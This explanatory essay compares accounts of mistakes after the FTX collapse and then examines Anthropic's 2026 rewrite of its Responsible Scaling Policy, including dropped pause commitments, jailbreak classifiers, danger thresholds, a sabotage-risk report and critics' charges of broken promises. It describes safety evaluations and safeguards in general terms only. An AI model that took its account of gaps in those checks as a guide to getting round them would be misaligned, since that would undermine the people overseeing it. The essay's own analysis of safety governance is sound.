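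Lawyers advised against admitting fault, and so did a commenter on MacAskill's post who had spent 20 years at a multinational company. The commenter argued that effective altruists should present themselves purely as victims of fraud, because the public would treat any regret as proof of guilt. Another commenter replied that outsiders would not believe this claim without credible evidence, and that companies in a scandal also tend to quickly remove the people closest to it. By 2024, MacAskill and Robinson had both gone against the first commenter's advice by saying that they or their organizations had made mistakes as well as suffered from someone else's.

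### Does closeness to FTX predict the explanation?

| Account | Tie to FTX | Errors admitted | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund staff, 2022 | Worked for or advised its foundation | None | Reputation, possible lawsuits |
| MacAskill, 2024 | Advised its foundation and praised its founder | Trusting too easily, publicity, overlapping roles | Reputation, possible lawsuits |
| CEA's mistakes page, 2024 | Belonged to a charity that took its money | None | Reputation, shared legal risk |
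| Robinson on Effective Ventures, 2024 | The charity took its money and shared two trustees with its foundation | Finances, donor checks, governance | Trust in the charity and its projects |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | Promoted its founder | Publicity, vetting, emphasis of its advice | Readers' trust, shared legal risk |
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | Took no donations | Forecasting | Reputation as a careful funder |

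Legal danger and the passage of time seem to explain when people admitted errors better than closeness to FTX does. The table doesn't show that people closer to FTX were less willing to admit fault. MacAskill signed the resignation statement, which admitted no error, and later wrote the most self-critical account. By then he had had 17 months to think, the investigation had ended, and Effective Ventures had settled with the FTX estate. Robinson's account also came after the settlement.

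An organization's closeness to FTX is a better predictor of which errors it admitted. 80,000 Hours regretted publicizing Bankman-Fried, and Open Philanthropy regretted the forecast of his funding that it had used in its plans. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because an organization that took no donations from FTX could not have failed to check it as a donor. It also means that no single account covers the whole relationship. Berger's letter, for example, says very little about what anyone had heard in 2018.

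Six accounts are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not independent, because the people who gave them had mostly worked with, funded or supervised one another. MacAskill was a trustee of the charity that housed both CEA and 80,000 Hours, and Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining the charity. MacAskill announced in *William MacAskill's Shortform* that he planned to leave the British board and stop being seen as "the face of" effective altruism, which would separate some of these roles.

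## Anthropic's 2026 account of why its scaling policy had to change

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a well-known promise to stop developing AI models if it could not make them safe enough. The organizations caught up in the collapse of FTX could put much of the blame on a fraudster, but Anthropic had nobody like that to blame. It published an explanation, and Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewriting of the policy, published a longer and franker one. Both admitted that parts of the old policy had failed, but critics mostly objected that Anthropic's staff had spent years telling people they could rely on it.

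### The original idea

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards it says it will have in place. Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR (then ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The company names a worrying capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards it would need before having a model with that capability. It then tests its models regularly and pauses if the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready. According to *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* (2023), part of the appeal was that even people who thought the risk was very small should be able to agree on warning signs.

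Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, and Anthropic hoped to define them once it knew more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

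The commitment always had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI, traces the history. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached or was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate.

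### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. | It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Protection against theft by states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
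| AI that can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. | Dropped |
| Risk Reports | None | Published every three to six months, and covering some unreleased models |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but is not bound to meet |

Anthropic weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards later. According to Williams and Freund, it used to start from a high standard that it might lower if competitors fell short, and it now starts from a lower one that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had, and it kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

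### Two explanations

Anthropic (2026) announced the new version in a post that assessed how the old one had worked. Karnofsky gave his own assessment the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

| | Anthropic | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | Stronger safeguards, similar policies at other companies, influence on new laws | Better defences against misuse, more published analysis of risks, some influence on laws |
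| Design errors | Thresholds were too ambiguous. | Thresholds were too ambiguous, and some goals were unachievable and distorted the company's judgment. |
| Governments and competitors | Governments acted slowly, and one company could not meet the highest standards alone. | Political will fell short of what he had hoped, but this was "pretty old news". |
| Misunderstanding | Not mentioned | Many people thought the policy was binding, and Anthropic was responsible for that impression. |

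The policy's best-supported success was in defending against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic built classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made them so robust without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Although this is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, he describes in detail how the policy made a difference. He was also unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. Anthropic did not express this doubt in its announcement.

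Anthropic and Karnofsky identified the same main design error. They had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, but found that tests often could not show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. Karnofsky called it "a mistake to imagine that there was a single 'risk line'". In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The uncertainty undermined Anthropic's plan to use each threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act.

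The other design error Karnofsky identified was more awkward for Anthropic, because the company had set its later goals by asking what would make the risk low, without asking what it could achieve. Most people took the higher levels to require protecting its models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models that needed this protection, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready except by pausing, possibly for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. Staff could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

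Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the thresholds, because declaring that they had could have badly damaged the company, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy updates that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, but the new policy then removed the entry-level researcher threshold.

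By Karnofsky's own account, some of this was a mistake even given what he knew at the time. When he first promoted RSPs, he already thought that a company could not protect its models from states if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting companies to push back on anything unrealistic and hoping they would eventually "figure something out". He was partly criticizing his own work, since he had helped design the original idea before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* had already predicted in 2023 that the framework would do harm by default, and it proposed building on established risk management instead.

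The hope that governments would act is easier to defend. In 2023, prominent researchers had just begun warning the public about catastrophic risks, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argued that voluntary action by companies wasn't enough but would make effective regulation easier. This was partly right. California, New York and the European Union now require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted policies like Anthropic's.

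However, Anthropic has some influence over the political will it says was lacking. Williams and Freund argue that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it does. A commenter on Karnofsky's post accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having talked down the idea of a pause for years. Still, one company's campaigning might not have changed much.

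Anthropic and Karnofsky ranked the causes differently. In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", meaning that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. He acknowledged in a footnote that his account differed from the company's, but said he believed both were honest. They may be, but Anthropic's account puts more weight on causes outside the company, while Karnofsky's puts more on an internal fault that the new policy is supposed to fix. Readers of company reports tend to reward that kind of admission.

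### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and that this would make it harder to trust any AI company's commitments. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of waiting until the day it wanted to release a dangerous model. He also thought the new policy went well beyond the old escape clause. Anthropic had previously reserved the right to follow a reckless competitor across a danger threshold if it would add little to the risk, but it was now prepared to cross one before any competitor did.

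The critics rely largely on employees' earlier statements. In 2023, someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were "very clear", and called such criticism exceedingly lazy. Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong head who had questioned Redwood's results, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast. He had been asking about an earlier impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and employees had pointed to the RSP as the firmer commitment. He thought the policy had helped Anthropic's staff avoid criticism for working there.

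Anthropic's defenders gave several replies:

- Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.
- He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted them to spur companies to improve their safeguards, give regulators practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks.
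- Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.
- Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

Anthropic's right to revise the policy doesn't settle the dispute. Most people would expect a company with that right to adjust the tests and safeguards, and would be surprised if it removed the commitment to stop. Anthropic has since described the old policy much as its critics do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company had committed to keeping its own risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description leaves out the escape clause, but given that Anthropic itself wrote it, it is hard to blame readers for taking the promise as unconditional.

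The most useful reply came from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new policy. He thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but agreed that similar things had probably happened. He wrote that Anthropic's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and that he was among those who had acted poorly. He also accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Karnofsky, who conceded less, took responsibility for the change and said that Anthropic had caused the false impression, but complained that people had turned a first draft into a "sacred cow". He wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected that.

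That remark supports one of the critics' points. Anthropic earned trust with the ambitious version and might have earned less by publishing the modest one. Still, the policy meant something even though Anthropic could change it. Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, so the old commitments were at least troublesome to drop, though Anthropic never had to pause because of them.

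Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but said that people who break promises should still be held to account. He and Karnofsky agree that the original commitment was a mistake, but disagree about whether Anthropic should face consequences for correcting it. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, and fears that punishing companies for changing course will make them hide their errors. But if changing course has no consequences, a company can benefit from making a promise and then drop it when keeping it becomes burdensome.

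### Was dropping the commitment better than keeping it?

Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was "rather negative", became more positive after studying the new policy. They compared three options:

- Anthropic could keep the commitment and really pause, which would mean falling behind and, in its view, losing its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot.
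- It could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks.

They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have attracted more attention than publishing a worrying report. They also noted that Anthropic had replaced the old commitment with few binding ones. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of very capable models.

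METR, which had helped invent RSPs, also had mixed feelings. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly without triggering an alarm. He saw the change as evidence that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

### Earlier admissions

Anthropic had already admitted to breaking its own rules once. After the RSP's first year, it reviewed its compliance and reported in October 2024 that it had fallen short in four ways:

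- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so its tests may have understated what models could do.
- In one area, its tests were not designed to show that models were far enough below a danger threshold.

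Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk, which is plausible at least for the three-day delay. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of the lapses, so publishing them took some candour, but they are small and technical. Anthropic responded to three of the four partly by changing its policy. It doubled the time allowed between tests, clarified the rule about tasks, and stopped requiring a precise safety margin. One of the two general lessons it drew was that its policies needed "more flexibility". Karnofsky reached the same conclusion 16 months later.

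Anthropic gave less explanation for a change it made in May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It decided that the safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing its models. Its official reason was that such thefts did not contribute much to the risks at that level. Karnofsky later wrote that some staff had believed the company was aiming for this protection, and that achieving it would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but Anthropic officially gave only the first, which did not suggest that it might have missed a target.

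### Self-interest

The new policy is very valuable to Anthropic commercially. Under the old one, it might soon have had to stop training its best models while competitors continued. Nine months after the change, Anthropic sold shares to the public. In his post, Karnofsky disclosed his job at Anthropic and his leading part in the revision, but not his marriage to one of the company's founders. This is the second time he has had a personal stake in judging a major decision about an AI company, after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

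These interests are a good reason to check the account, but they don't show that it is false. Suppose a company that sincerely thought its policy was harming safety would publish an explanation like this one 80% of the time, and a company that only wanted to avoid an expensive pause would do so 70% of the time. An observer who started at even odds should be only 53% confident that the company is sincere after reading it. The explanation is weak evidence of sincerity, so the observer has to check the individual claims.

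Some of those claims have support from people with less to gain. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting models from the most capable states was "currently not possible", but RAND was describing Level 5, its highest security standard. The standard that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation is roughly Level 4, so the report does not show that meeting it was impossible for Anthropic. The full results of the laboratory trial, which Karnofsky described as forthcoming, would make it easier to assess the claim that tests cannot settle how dangerous a model is.

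Karnofsky also wrote things that a company spokesman would probably have left out. He agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. These statements make Anthropic's other voluntary commitments look weaker too, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he has kept private a document he wrote about when he would want Anthropic to pause, so outsiders cannot later compare it with what the company does.

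### After version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it clarified that it could pause even where the policy did not require it to. It then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it reduced the minimum audience for the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 staff, because some of the contents were very sensitive.

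Anthropic also redefined one threshold twice and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", which supports Karnofsky's point that thresholds are hard to write. The threshold is meant to identify when AI has begun to dramatically speed up AI research. Under the July version, this part of the threshold does not apply if AI tools make research much faster but other factors keep overall progress from speeding up. Anthropic argued that the existing trend might then continue. The change is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. A separate test still applies if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

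The goals in the new Roadmap have been easier to check. In February, Anthropic set itself a January 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal was not obviously too easy, but it judged the result itself.

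In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down although no policy required it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) still called a complete pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the industry had to slow down. He delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, so it is again recommending more for the industry than it will do alone.

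Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but that its record "validates the overall strategy". He named none of the mistakes in that passage. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't.

In his April post about the RSP, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The six-week delay is probably too short to count, and investors do not seem to have thought it would be expensive, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. A harder test may come soon, because Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).
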